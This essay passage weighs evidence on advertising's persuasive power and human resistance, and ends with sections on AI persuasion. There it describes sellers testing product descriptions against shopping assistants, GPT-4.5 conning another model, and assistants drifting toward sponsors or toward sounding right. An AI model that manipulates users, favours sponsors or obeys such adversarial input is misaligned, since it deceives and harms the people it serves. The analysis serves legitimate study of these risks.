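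One of the two figures must be wrong. If the yearly figure is right, the rise over half a century is about 2 percent of the simple average of 0.09, which is too small to suggest that sellers got better at persuading or that audiences became harder to persuade.

The researchers also support the claim of a rise with their finding that advertising on the internet, the newest medium, has the highest elasticity. In their main sample, its elasticity is between 0.01 and 0.07 higher than that of other advertising, depending on the model. In a larger sample of 1,096 estimates from 93 studies, which added estimates for whole product categories, the advantage was only 0.003, with a standard error of 0.008, and their procedure for simplifying the model dropped it altogether. They prefer the main sample for judging individual brands, but an advantage that nearly vanishes when the sample doubles is weak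 evidence of a trend. Estimates from online sales records are also prone to attribute sales to advertisements that didn't cause them, as the Facebook experiments showed.

### Split-cable experiments on television

In split-cable tests, some households see fewer commercials than others, and their purchases show what sales would have been without the extra ones. Leonard Lodish and his colleagues analyzed 389 of these tests, which advertisers ran between 1982 and 1988, and published the results in 1995. The average advertising elasticity for established products was 0.05. According to *Case Studies in Advertising*, an online textbook chapter, about half of the tests of heavier advertising found no significant effect on sales.

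Many of the tests were too small to detect a gain in sales. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) point out in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* that a test could include at most about 3,000 households. If a test splits them evenly, and the standard deviation of households' spending on the brand is twice the average, the standard error is about 7 percent of sales. A measured gain then has to reach about 14 percent to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. But at an elasticity of 0.05, showing 50 percent more commercials raises sales by only about 2 percent.

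Knowledge at Wharton's *How and When Advertising Works* reports that television advertising, when it worked, raised sales by 18 percent on average. In tests this small, averaging only the successes would produce a figure of about this size because of the winner's curse, so it is weak evidence of what a typical campaign achieves.

For established brands, extra advertising usually worked only when something else changed too, such as the message or the choice of programs. Lodish concluded that brands had to change their message often, because customers grew bored. This is resistance only to a particular message, and a new one can overcome it.

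Some of the effect also lasted. *A Summary of Fifty-Five In-Market Experimental Estimates of the Long-Term Effect* describes tests in which one group of households saw more commercials than another for a year, and researchers tracked both for two more years. Knowledge at Wharton reports that advertising that raised sales in the first year had about twice that effect in the long run, while advertising that didn't work at first didn't work later either.

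*An Analysis of Real World TV Advertising Tests*, by Hu, Lodish and Krieger, updated the work in 2007 with newer tests. In a later paper, *An Update of Real-World TV Advertising Tests*, Hu, Hayati and colleagues report that tests completed up to 2003 suggested heavier advertising for established products had become more effective since the mid-1990s. By 2007 the typical commercial had shrunk from a minute to 30 seconds and viewers had spread across many more channels, either of which could plausibly have weakened television advertising.

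That is the best experimental evidence that audiences had not become harder to persuade. However, advertisers chose which campaigns to test. Once the first study had shown them that extra airings of a tired commercial rarely worked, they may have run such tests mainly when they had something new to show. That would improve the average result even if viewers hadn't changed.

### The advertising of 288 brands

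Shapiro and colleagues estimated advertising elasticities for 288 established brands of packaged goods, using sales in 12,671 American stores between 2010 and 2014. They used the same model for every brand and reported every result, which rules out publication selection bias. They compared each store's sales in weeks with more and less television advertising, after removing seasonal patterns and national trends. The study wasn't an experiment, but television advertising varies somewhat haphazardly from place to place. Advertisers buy as much as 80 percent of their airtime well in advance, then have to take whatever slots are left in each local market.

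The median elasticity was 0.014 and the average 0.023. Without the adjustments for store, season and trend, the median was 0.030, so about half of the apparent effect came from firms advertising where and when people were already buying. A check using only counties on either side of a border between two television markets, where similar people see different amounts of advertising, gave almost the same median, 0.0136.

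For two-thirds of the brands, the elasticity was statistically indistinguishable from zero. About 7 percent had a significantly negative one. If advertising had no effect, chance would produce about 2.5 percent, so some bias probably remains in the estimates. The researchers also calculated that, if manufacturers keep 30 percent of the retail price as profit before advertising, the median brand lost 88 cents of every dollar it spent on an extra week of advertising. More than 80 percent of brands lost money on that week.

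The average elasticity of 0.023 is roughly half of Lodish's 0.05, and Shapiro and colleagues say the difference is consistent with television advertising becoming less effective over three decades. But Lodish studied campaigns that advertisers had chosen to test, while Shapiro and colleagues studied large brands whether or not anyone was testing their advertising, which could also explain the difference. Brands may also have been spending more, which lowers the elasticity because each extra dollar adds less than the one before. And if Hu and colleagues are right that effectiveness had improved by 2003, it would have had to fall steeply within about ten years. Different methods seem more likely to explain much of the gap.

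Even if television advertising became less effective, audiences may not have become more resistant to advertising in general. Someone who looks at her phone during commercials is harder to reach by television, but an advertisement on the phone may reach her instead.

### Click rates since 1994

Online click rates have fallen more sharply than any other indicator. In October 1994 the website HotWired ran some of the first banner advertisements, and by the usual account 44 percent of the people who saw AT&T's banner clicked on it. The advertisements in Exner and colleagues' recent data drew about 7 clicks per 1,000 showings, less than one-sixtieth of that rate.

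The 1994 click rate reflects curiosity as much as persuasion, since few of the people who saw the advertisement had ever seen a banner before. Later declines in click rates also have causes other than resistance. Suppose 4 percent of a page's visitors click on its only advertisement. If the site adds nine more advertisements and the same 4 percent of visitors each click on one, the average click rate per advertisement falls to 0.4 percent.

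Cheaper ad space also lowers the click rate. If a click is worth 50 cents to an advertiser and each showing costs 2 cents, the advertiser needs a click rate of 4 percent to break even. At 0.2 cents per showing, it needs only 0.4 percent, so it can afford to buy worse positions and reach less interested people. Similarly, the response rate for credit card mail reached a record low in the year the industry mailed a record number of offers.

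Click rates can also rise without anyone becoming easier to persuade. Meta says, for example, that click rates on Facebook rose when its software got better at matching advertisements to people.

### Recall of television commercials

Viewers' recall of television advertising is widely reported to have fallen from 34 percent in 1965 to 8 percent in 1990. Recall figures are hard to compare across decades because they depend on how soon an interviewer asks and whether the interviewer names the type of product.

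Shorter commercials would lower recall even if viewers paid as much attention as ever. If a four-minute break contains four one-minute commercials and the average viewer remembers two, recall is 50 percent. If the same break later contains eight 30-second commercials and the viewer still remembers two, recall is 25 percent. She may well remember fewer than two, because each commercial has half as much time to make an impression.

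A fall in recall doesn't necessarily mean a fall in sales. The Dutch lottery's advertisements raised ticket sales for about three hours, and a person could buy a ticket in that time and forget the commercial by the next morning.

### Blocking and avoidance

Ad blockers seem to be the clearest sign of resistance to advertising, because people have to choose to install them, but their use may not mean that resistance has grown. In surveys, roughly a third of internet users say they use one at least some of the time. People have always avoided advertising when they could, by turning the page or leaving the room during commercials. Software makes avoidance nearly effortless, so more people may block advertising now without disliking it more than their parents did. Many also install blockers to speed up web pages or protect their privacy, whether or not advertising persuades them.

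Ad avoidance can make advertising look more effective. Suppose 1,000 people see an advertisement, and 700 of them respond at a rate of 1 percent, while the other 300, who dislike advertising, respond at 0.2 percent. The overall response rate is 0.76 percent. If the 300 install ad blockers, the advertiser reaches only the other 700 and the response rate rises to 1 percent. The advertiser has lost about 8 percent of its sales, but someone who looked only at the response rate would conclude that the audience had become much easier to persuade.

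### What advertising is worth to a firm that sets its budget well

How much firms spend on advertising could be a better indicator, because a firm should spend more when advertising works better. In 1954 the economists Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner worked out how much. Their rule is:

advertising ÷ sales = advertising elasticity ÷ price elasticity

Price elasticity is the percentage of sales volume that a firm loses when it raises its price by 1 percent. Suppose it is 2.5 for a brand with $100 million in sales. If the brand has set its price to maximize profit, its profit before advertising is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40 percent, of sales. A 1 percent price rise would bring in $1 million more from the same volume but lose 2.5 percent of the $40 million profit, which is also $1 million. The brand therefore has nothing to gain by changing its price.

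Suppose the advertising elasticity is 0.12 and the brand spends $4 million on advertising. Spending 1 percent more costs $40,000 and raises sales by 0.12 percent, or $120,000. At a 40 percent margin, those sales bring in $48,000, more than the $40,000 cost, so the brand should spend more. At $4.8 million, another 1 percent costs $48,000, the same as it brings in, so the brand should stop there. That is 4.8 percent of sales, or 0.12 ÷ 2.5. The table applies the rule to other advertising elasticities, with the price elasticity still at 2.5.

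| Advertising elasticity | Where it comes from | Best advertising budget, as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | Pooled average, 1984 | 8.8% |
| 0.12 | Pooled average, 2011 | 4.8% |
| 0.05 | Split-cable tests, 1980s | 2.0% |
| 0.023 | Average of 288 brands, 2010 to 2014 | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | Illustration | 0.4% |
| 0.0008 | Corrected short-term average, 2025 | 0.03% |

The rule uses the total effect of advertising, including sales in later months, so the short-term figures in the table understate the best budget. Korkames and colleagues' long-term estimate of 0.03 would put the best budget at 1.2 percent of sales, but that estimate too is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

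The median brand in Shapiro and colleagues' data spent 2.8 percent of its sales on television advertising. The median price elasticity was about 1.6 and the median advertising elasticity was 0.014. Dividing the second by the first, as the rule prescribes, suggests a budget of about 0.9 percent of sales. With the 30 percent margin that the researchers consider realistic for a manufacturer, the best budget would be about 0.4 percent. These figures are rough because the medians come from different brands, but they suggest that many brands were spending several times too much.

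Korkames and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation for small elasticities. They argue that if experience and competition have already pushed firms close to the best budget, a small change in advertising should have little effect. But although an extra dollar of advertising adds no net profit at the best budget, it still has to raise sales by enough to cover its cost. Under the rule, a brand that spends 2.8 percent of its sales on advertising and has a price elasticity of 2.5 would have an advertising elasticity of 0.07 at its best budget. An elasticity close to zero would mean that the brand was spending far too much.

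### Advertising's share of GDP

If advertising elasticities had fallen by half while price elasticities stayed the same, firms following the rule would have halved their advertising as a share of sales. But Lewis and colleagues put advertising at a fairly steady 2 percent of American GDP since the First World War.

Advertising's share of GDP appears lower in a newer estimate. Shapiro and colleagues cite a total of $256 billion for American advertising in 2019, of which $66 billion went to television. The total was about 1.2 percent of that year's GDP of about $21.4 trillion. But totals differ in whether they include direct mail, directories and the cost of making the advertisements, which may explain part of the gap between 2 and 1.2 percent.

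Even a reliable series for advertising's share of GDP would be hard to interpret. If online shopping made it easier to compare prices, price elasticities would rise and the best advertising budget would fall, even if advertisements persuaded people as well as before. The share would also fall if more of GDP came from little-advertised things such as government services. A steady share is weak evidence that persuasion has held steady, because most firms can't measure their returns well enough to set the best budget. A company that budgets the same percentage of sales as last year will keep that percentage constant whether or not its customers become harder to persuade.

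### Rivals who improve together

Competition can hide an improvement in sellers' skill even from someone with perfect data. Suppose two brands of jacket share a market of $100 million, and each brand's share depends on how strong its advertising is compared with the other's. The strength of a brand's advertising, S, is the amount it spends multiplied by how persuasive its advertisements are. Brand A's share is:

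A's share = Sₐ^0.1 ÷ (Sₐ^0.1 + S_b^0.1)

If the two brands are equally strong, each has half the market. If brand A finds a way to make its advertisements twice as persuasive, its share rises to 51.7 percent, which is worth $1.7 million a year. Brand B then has a good reason to copy the method, and when it does, each returns to 50 percent.

After both sellers double their persuasive skill, total sales and market shares are the same as before. In this model a brand's advertising elasticity is 0.1 times its rival's share, so it stays at 0.05. The budget given by the Dorfman–Steiner rule is therefore unchanged, and so is advertising's share of sales. If each shopper clicks on at most one jacket advertisement, the click rate can stay the same too.

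A rise in resistance wouldn't show up in market shares either. If shoppers became half as responsive to both brands, each brand's strength would halve and their shares would stay the same.

The model unrealistically implies that a brand would sell nothing if it stopped advertising. Suppose instead that each brand has 100 points without advertising, that advertising adds 5 points, and that market share is proportional to points. When both brands advertise, each has half the market. If only brand A stopped, it would have 100 of the 205 points, or 48.8 percent of the market, so its advertising lifts its sales by about 2.5 percent. If both brands' advertisements became twice as strong and added 10 points each, brand A would still have half the market, but it would have 47.6 percent if it alone stopped advertising. The lift would double to 5 percent, and the elasticity would nearly double too.

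Experiments that withhold advertising from some people could detect an improvement in advertising that does not show up in sales figures, but only if researchers had run comparable experiments on comparable products decades apart.

It is unclear how much rivals' advertising cancels out in practice. *Brand Marketing*, another online textbook chapter, draws on a 2008 study of packaged goods by Peter Danaher, André Bonfrer and Sanjay Dhar, which found that a brand's advertising elasticity falls when competitors advertise in the same week. It also found that if all the brands cut back, each would get more response from its remaining advertising. If rivals all advertised more, then, each brand's advertising would look weaker, and someone who studied a single brand might mistakenly conclude that the audience had become harder to persuade.

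Shapiro and colleagues also estimated how a brand's sales respond to the advertising of its largest competitor. If the two were mainly taking customers from each other, as the jacket brands do, the effect should be negative and about as large as the effect of the brand's own advertising. The average effect was −0.0025, about a tenth the size of the 0.023 for the brand's own advertising. About 10 percent of brands lost a statistically significant amount of sales when their rival advertised, and about 10 percent gained, perhaps because a commercial for one brand of soup reminds people to buy soup. The estimates for individual brands are imprecise, and a brand may lose sales to many small competitors instead of one large one, so the data don't rule out cancellation. But they give little reason to think that cancellation hides a large improvement in these brands' advertising.

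## The argument that optimizers are outpacing human resistance

Small advertising effects on packaged goods before 2015 won't reassure someone who thinks the contest between sellers and buyers has only recently become unequal. The worry rests on four premises:

1. Sellers' capacity to search for persuasive messages has grown by orders of magnitude.
2. More search produces more persuasion.
3. Human resistance grows slowly or not at all.
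4. AI removes the limits that have kept the gains small.

If all four are true, commercial persuasion will outpace people's resistance to it. Advertising could get better at producing sales, and it could also slowly change what people want. Experiments can detect the first effect but mostly can't detect the second.

Vance Packard worried about both in 1957. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith worried mainly about what people want. In a passage reprinted in Digital History's *Cultural Critics of Advertisements*, he suggested that without massive persuasion, growing abundance might have made people less interested in acquiring more goods. James Williams, a former Google strategist, applied the worry to software in his 2018 book *Stand Out of Our Light*. He compares much of today's software to a navigation device that takes drivers somewhere they didn't ask to go, because designers aim for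 clicks and time on the screen rather than users' own goals.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, asked whether AI would help persuaders outpace human resistance. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Kokotajlo expected the tools to improve gradually and defenses to improve too, leaving people somewhat worse at working out together what is true. Barnes, in a 2021 essay that draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, estimated that the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as that from AI systems with the wrong goals. Both focused mostly on politics and ideology, and treated advertising as one use of the technology and a source of money for it.

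The sociologist Michael Schudson and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier are the best-known skeptics. Schudson, in *Advertising, The Uneasy Persuasion*, concluded that advertising is not nearly as important, effective or scientific as its advocates or its critics imagine. Mercier (2020), in *Not Born Yesterday*, went further, arguing that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, including advertising.

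### Whether sellers search more than they did

The first premise has the most support. Hopkins and his colleagues tried about ten plans a year for their food client, while the larger internet companies start roughly 25,000 variants a year, or 2,500 times as many. Schudson's doubts about the science behind advertising are outdated on this point. When he wrote in 1984, advertisers had no way to run thousands of controlled experiments. They worked from ambiguous market research and "an eclecticism of common sense", according to Kirkus Reviews.

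But testing more ads also requires more responses from people, whose time is limited. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Mercier said the idea that AI would let a propagandist test many more messages assumes people will read them, since otherwise the propagandist gets no feedback. Sellers, too, can learn which ads work only when people spend time where software records their responses. That time has grown as shopping and entertainment moved online, but it can't keep growing by orders of magnitude.

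### Whether more search produces more persuasion

The second premise is true but weaker than it sounds. The gain from picking the best of several variants grows much more slowly than the number tested, unless a few variants are far better than the rest. Some of the optimization also goes into finding people who were about to buy anyway.

Kokotajlo gives the best reason to expect larger gains. He thinks many persuasion strategies work only when every detail is right, and that no human persuader has had enough conversations to get them right. In his example, software learns to challenge people in a certain group on one topic until they get flustered, then sympathize and change the subject. A week later, half of them accept a related argument that only 10 percent would otherwise have accepted.

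If a single conversation could raise the success rate from 10 to 50 percent, researchers would probably have noticed by now. By the rule for online experiments, detecting that effect takes about 21 people per script, so 21,000 people would be enough to test 1,000 scripts. The 2025 study of political persuasion had almost 77,000 participants, and choosing the most promising of a dozen replies at every turn added at most 2.3 points out of 100. Nobody seems to have searched through conversations that continue for weeks, so they could allow a powerful strategy that hasn't been discovered.

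### Whether resistance grows too slowly

Mercier thinks humans started out suspicious and became more trusting, and that people who worry about slow-growing resistance wrongly assume the reverse. He told Wiblin why, using an argument he credits to Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Communication lasts only if both the sender and the receiver benefit on average, because animals would evolve to stop listening if listening mostly harmed them.

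Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. A sick or injured gazelle can't do this, so the dogs can rely on the signal and look for easier prey. A fetus has no such reliable way to signal how much food it needs, so it and its mother produce ever more competing hormones without communicating anything. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points out where something is, because they have little reason to trust others. Humans accept far more information from one another, and Mercier argues that this could evolve only because they became good at checking it.

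On this view, people who can't check a message keep the opinion they already have. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* similarly argues that because other people's incentives rarely match our own, it makes sense to favor our own belief when someone contradicts it, unless we trust that person or hear a good argument. Resistance then doesn't have to grow as fast as sellers' skill. For example, shoppers who discover that anyone can fake a convincing product video can stop believing product videos. strategy+business' *The evolution of trust* applies the point to the merchant John Wanamaker, who supposedly said that half his advertising money was wasted but he didn't know which half; Mercier would say that all of it was wasted.

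Mercier (2017) acknowledged that an "adaptive lag" might leave people gullible in the face of clever marketing, because their defenses evolved before marketing existed. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people are much less gullible than many suppose, but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

Advertisements also often make no claim that anyone could check. In the chapter *Advertising as Capitalist Realism*, Schudson describes the theory of Herbert Krugman, a market researcher at General Electric, that television commercials work because viewers find them too trivial to raise their defenses against. According to the theory, commercials slightly change how viewers picture a brand, but the change has no effect until they see the brand on a supermarket shelf and it looks somehow different. *Vagueness as an implicit-encoding persuasive strategy* adds that people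 become critical when someone openly tries to change their minds, but give less scrutiny to conclusions they reach themselves because those feel like their own. For example, a commercial that shows a happy family with a soft drink leaves viewers to draw their own conclusion about the drink.

Mercier's argument is therefore strongest when someone asks people to believe something that could do them serious harm. It is weaker when they choose between two similar soft drinks, because a mistake would hardly matter and they have little reason to be on guard. The shoppers who let a chatbot steer them to sponsored books also had little reason to be on guard, because every book was free.

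People also learn much faster than they evolve. Schudson cites a study by Thomas Robertson and John Rossiter in which children's trust in commercials fell sharply between first and fifth grade, although their liking for them fell less. Virginia Postrel's essay *The Pleasures of Persuasion* argues that the advertising men of the mid-twentieth century made consumers increasingly immune to the techniques those men favored. The third premise is therefore often false when applied to a single technique.

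Kokotajlo replies that sellers now learn faster too. Past propagandists relied on slow and unreliable signals, while software can learn constantly from a whole population. Suppose a seller discovers one new trick a month, each trick raises sales by 2 percent, and its effect halves every three months as people learn to resist it. The combined gain will level off at about 10 percent. If the seller discovers two tricks a month, it will level off at about 18 percent. The gain will keep growing only if the seller discovers tricks at an ever faster rate or finds some that people don't learn to resist.

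### Supernormal stimuli

In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied newly hatched herring gulls, which beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. The chicks pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands. He called such an object a supernormal stimulus, meaning an exaggerated imitation that triggers an instinctive response more strongly than the natural thing.

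Many products seem to work on people in the same way. Wiblin gave Mercier the example of nacho-cheese-flavored Doritos. Wiblin argued that human taste evolved to find a healthy diet among natural foods, but food scientists have since designed snacks that taste better than anything in nature. Mercier replied that people do surprisingly well, since even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10 percent.

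His figure is less reassuring than he suggests, because small errors can do harm if they always go in the same direction. On a diet of 2,500 calories a day, 10 percent is 250 calories. By a common rule of thumb in nutrition research, every extra 24 calories a day eventually adds about one kilogram, so a person who always overeats by 10 percent will end up about 10 kilograms heavier.

Mercier's own theory suggests why sellers may exploit people more successfully through snacks than through advertisements. People evolved better defenses against messages than against flavors, because other people often had a reason to mislead our ancestors, while the taste of ripe fruit was usually reliable. A seller can therefore often gain more by perfecting a snack than by perfecting its commercial. This distinction doesn't apply to products made of messages, such as social media feeds and AI companions,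 where the seller can test the persuasion and the product together. Williams is mainly concerned with these products.

### A slow change that no short test could find

If clothing advertisements together raise the amount people want to spend on clothes by 1 percent a year, then after 40 years people will want to spend 49 percent more than they would have without the advertisements. If 1,000 campaigns a year contribute equally, each adds a thousandth of 1 percent. Assuming spending varies as much as it did in the Yahoo experiments, an experiment would need about 18 trillion people in each group to detect one campaign's contribution, more than 2,000 times the world's population.

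Even with enough people, an ordinary experiment couldn't measure the total change from a thousand campaigns, because its control group would miss only one of them. A researcher would have to keep some people away from all clothing advertising for years, and those people would still see what their friends were wearing.

A change like this could have happened without the experiments in earlier sections detecting it. According to an account in The New York Review of Books, it did happen in the last quarter of the nineteenth century, when factory output grew dramatically, people's desire to consume did not keep pace, and advertising had to persuade them to want mass-produced goods. Schudson thinks this gives advertising too much credit. He points out that Tocqueville described Americans as eager for material improvement in the 1830s, when advertising was little more than lists of patent medicines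 in newspapers. Kirkus Reviews summarizes another of his cases, in which women took up cigarettes in the 1920s before advertisers encouraged them to, and milder tobacco and women's growing independence explain much of the change.

Schudson does think advertising may shape people's values even where it doesn't greatly change what they buy. He argues that it borrows values people already hold, such as affection between parents and children, and presents them as everything people value. This influence would be hard to confirm or refute. Researchers could compare American cities that got television several years apart, but television brought programs as well as commercials.

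Sellers could not deliberately optimize for such a change, because they could not measure it and their competitors would share the benefit. Optimization could still produce it by accident. If advertisements that make people ashamed of last year's coat also do well in two-week tests, sellers will run more of them, and the shame may build up.

### Whether AI removes the limits

AI has made variants cheap, but it can't add to the hours in a day or the money buyers have to spend.

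Barnes thought the most important limit was personal attention, because friends and partners probably influence people far more than the media do, and nobody could give every customer a friend. She described a companion program that, after some months, would form an emotional bond with half the people who tried it and influence their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. In one of her pessimistic scenarios, such companions are free to use and marketers pay for them to recommend brands. She also thought that persuasion suits machine learning, because conversations are short and provide plenty of feedback. But she doubted that a large industry would necessarily do good research, since an AI company, not a drug company, developed the protein-folding program AlphaFold. That doubt applies less to advertising, because Google and Meta develop AI themselves.

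An hour a day with a companion is 365 hours a year, about 1,600 times as long as the 14-minute conversations in recent experiments. Much of the disagreement about the fourth premise is over whether the influence would build up or wear off over that time.

Mercier still sees attention as the main limit. He told Wiblin that an AI might one day write a more persuasive book than any human, but that almost nobody would read it, and those who did would mostly have strong views already. He accepted that personal conversation works. In one experiment he mentioned, canvassers talked with people at their homes for 20 minutes about transgender rights, which changed attitudes by a small but measurable amount. He found it hard to imagine doing this on a large scale.

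A chatbot can now do that with anyone willing to talk, so this part of his case has weakened. He also said that language models weren't his field. His point about attention has held up better, since only about 8 percent of visitors in Tannenbaum's data typed anything to a shop's chatbot.

OpenAI has given mixed signals about AI persuasion. In October 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks as possible sources of severe harm, and said it would deal with the risk through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. That decision shows only that OpenAI didn't put persuasion in the same category as biological weapons, and is not evidence that the technology is weak.

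Some earlier forecasts can now be compared with evidence. A commenter on Barnes's essay described a scenario in which content made with the AI tools of 2025 was twice as persuasive as similar content from 2020. In the field tests of notifications and emails, the best AI version beat the best human one by less than half that margin, and only in how many people opened the message. In late 2021, Kokotajlo was unsure that chatbots would ever become a big deal and thought other tools might always be better at persuasion. In experiments, conversation has been the most effective form per person, but software that chooses which advertisement each person sees still affects far more people.

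### A buyer whose own AI reads the advertisements

Suppose a cyclist asks her AI assistant to buy a waterproof jacket without a hood for under $200. The assistant reads the listings, so she never sees them. An attractive photograph has no value to a program that compares seams, prices and return policies. Easier price comparison would also lower the most profitable level of ad spending. Resistance would improve as fast as developers can update the software, because each fix would protect every user, whereas a person who sees through a trick helps only herself and perhaps her friends.

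Sellers would then start optimizing for the assistant. Kokotajlo calls the extreme case the "Imperius Curse", after the Harry Potter spell that controls its victim. He means an input that gets its target to agree to almost anything. He presumed that it wouldn't work on people but might work on AI systems, because an attacker could steal a copy and experiment on it until something succeeded. A seller wouldn't need to steal a shopping assistant that anyone can use. At a cent per attempt, it could try a million product descriptions for $10,000, and the assistant wouldn't remember the earlier ones. The seller would no longer be limited by the size of its test audience, as it is when it experiments on people. If ten million people use the same assistant, a successful trick will affect all of them until somebody notices.

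There is already some evidence that AI systems can manipulate one another. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that GPT-4.5, playing a con artist, got another OpenAI model to hand over pretend money in more than half of their simulated conversations. GPT-4.5 succeeded partly by asking for only two or three dollars. The target model had no special protection.

The outcome also depends on who pays for the assistant. If it earns a commission on each sale, its developer has a reason to train it on completed purchases, and the assistant may start to favor sponsors even if nobody asked it to. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), some researchers define AI deception broadly, to include any output that leads to false beliefs, whether or not the system intends it. By that definition, the assistant could deceive its user without anyone planning it.

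Barnes saw a related danger in assistants that learn from their users' approval. Asking people whether an explanation convinced them is easier than paying an expert to check it, so developers may end up training assistants to sound right. She therefore thought it important for people to adopt truthful assistants before persuasive AI became powerful. Otherwise, whoever controlled the persuasive systems could influence which assistants people trusted.

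### The comparison with trained models

AI safety researchers often use human drives to illustrate how training can go wrong. Evolution favored people who left more descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and sex instead of a wish for descendants. For most of human history those drives led people to leave descendants, but modern people with the same drives drink soda and use contraception. By analogy, a model may learn a goal that matches its developers' goal in training and differs from it elsewhere. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which had worked as well during training as learning to get the coin.

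For more than a century, advertisers have searched for ways to exploit human drives that formed in a different environment. Their results have been milder than that history suggests. In Shapiro and colleagues' data, doubling television advertising would have raised the average established brand's sales by only about 2 percent. A pessimist about AI might have expected people to be easier to exploit.

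But this gives little reassurance about AI models. Nobody was looking for the coin position that would most confuse Langosco's program, whereas an advertiser is an adaptive adversary, one that changes its approach according to how the target responds. A closer parallel is a user who tries thousands of prompts to find one that makes a chatbot break its rules. The chatbot is an easier target than a buyer because the user can start afresh after every failure, while a buyer remembers the last trick and can walk away. A model also has only the defenses its developers gave it, whereas Mercier's argument implies that people have defenses that evolved specifically against misleading messages.

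Small average effects in advertising are no evidence about rare AI failures. A seller profits from the average response of millions of people, so a small average effect means that exploitation isn't working very well. But someone responsible for a powerful AI system has to worry about rare failures, because one disastrous action in a million could matter more than everything the system did correctly.

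### The pessimistic and the optimistic reading

A pessimist can accept every measurement of advertising's effects and still worry, because an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If advertising raises spending on online gambling by 0.5 percent, every gambler may be spending 0.5 percent more, or one gambler in 200 may have doubled his spending while the rest spend the same as before. Schudson considered children, the poor, and people who move often or can't move at all more vulnerable than others. Wiblin makes a similar point about dubious investments, where most people ignore the pitch but the one in 20 who believes it can get into a lot of trouble. Better prediction could increase the harm by helping advertisers find these people.

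The pessimist can also point out that sellers choose what to measure. They track clicks and sales but rarely check whether buyers regret the purchase a year later. A platform could raise profits for years by gradually wearing down its customers' self-control, and its experiments would show a series of successes.

An optimist can accept that the search for persuasive messages has grown enormously and that AI will make it cheaper still. But the typical change that companies test still does almost nothing, and many of the real gains came from helping people find what they already wanted or reminding them to buy it. Buyers can also leave, return what they bought, or let software shop for them. Barnes was worried, but she thought that most earlier alarms about the public's declining judgment had proved wrong and that new ones should therefore need stronger evidence. The subliminal advertising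 scare is a good example of why.

The optimist's weak point is the lack of evidence about long relationships with an AI system that earns money from sellers. To get some, researchers could randomly give people either an assistant that earns commissions or one that doesn't, and compare their total spending and regrets after a year. If the standard deviation of yearly spending is 70 percent of the average, detecting a 5 percent difference would take only about 3,100 people in each group.
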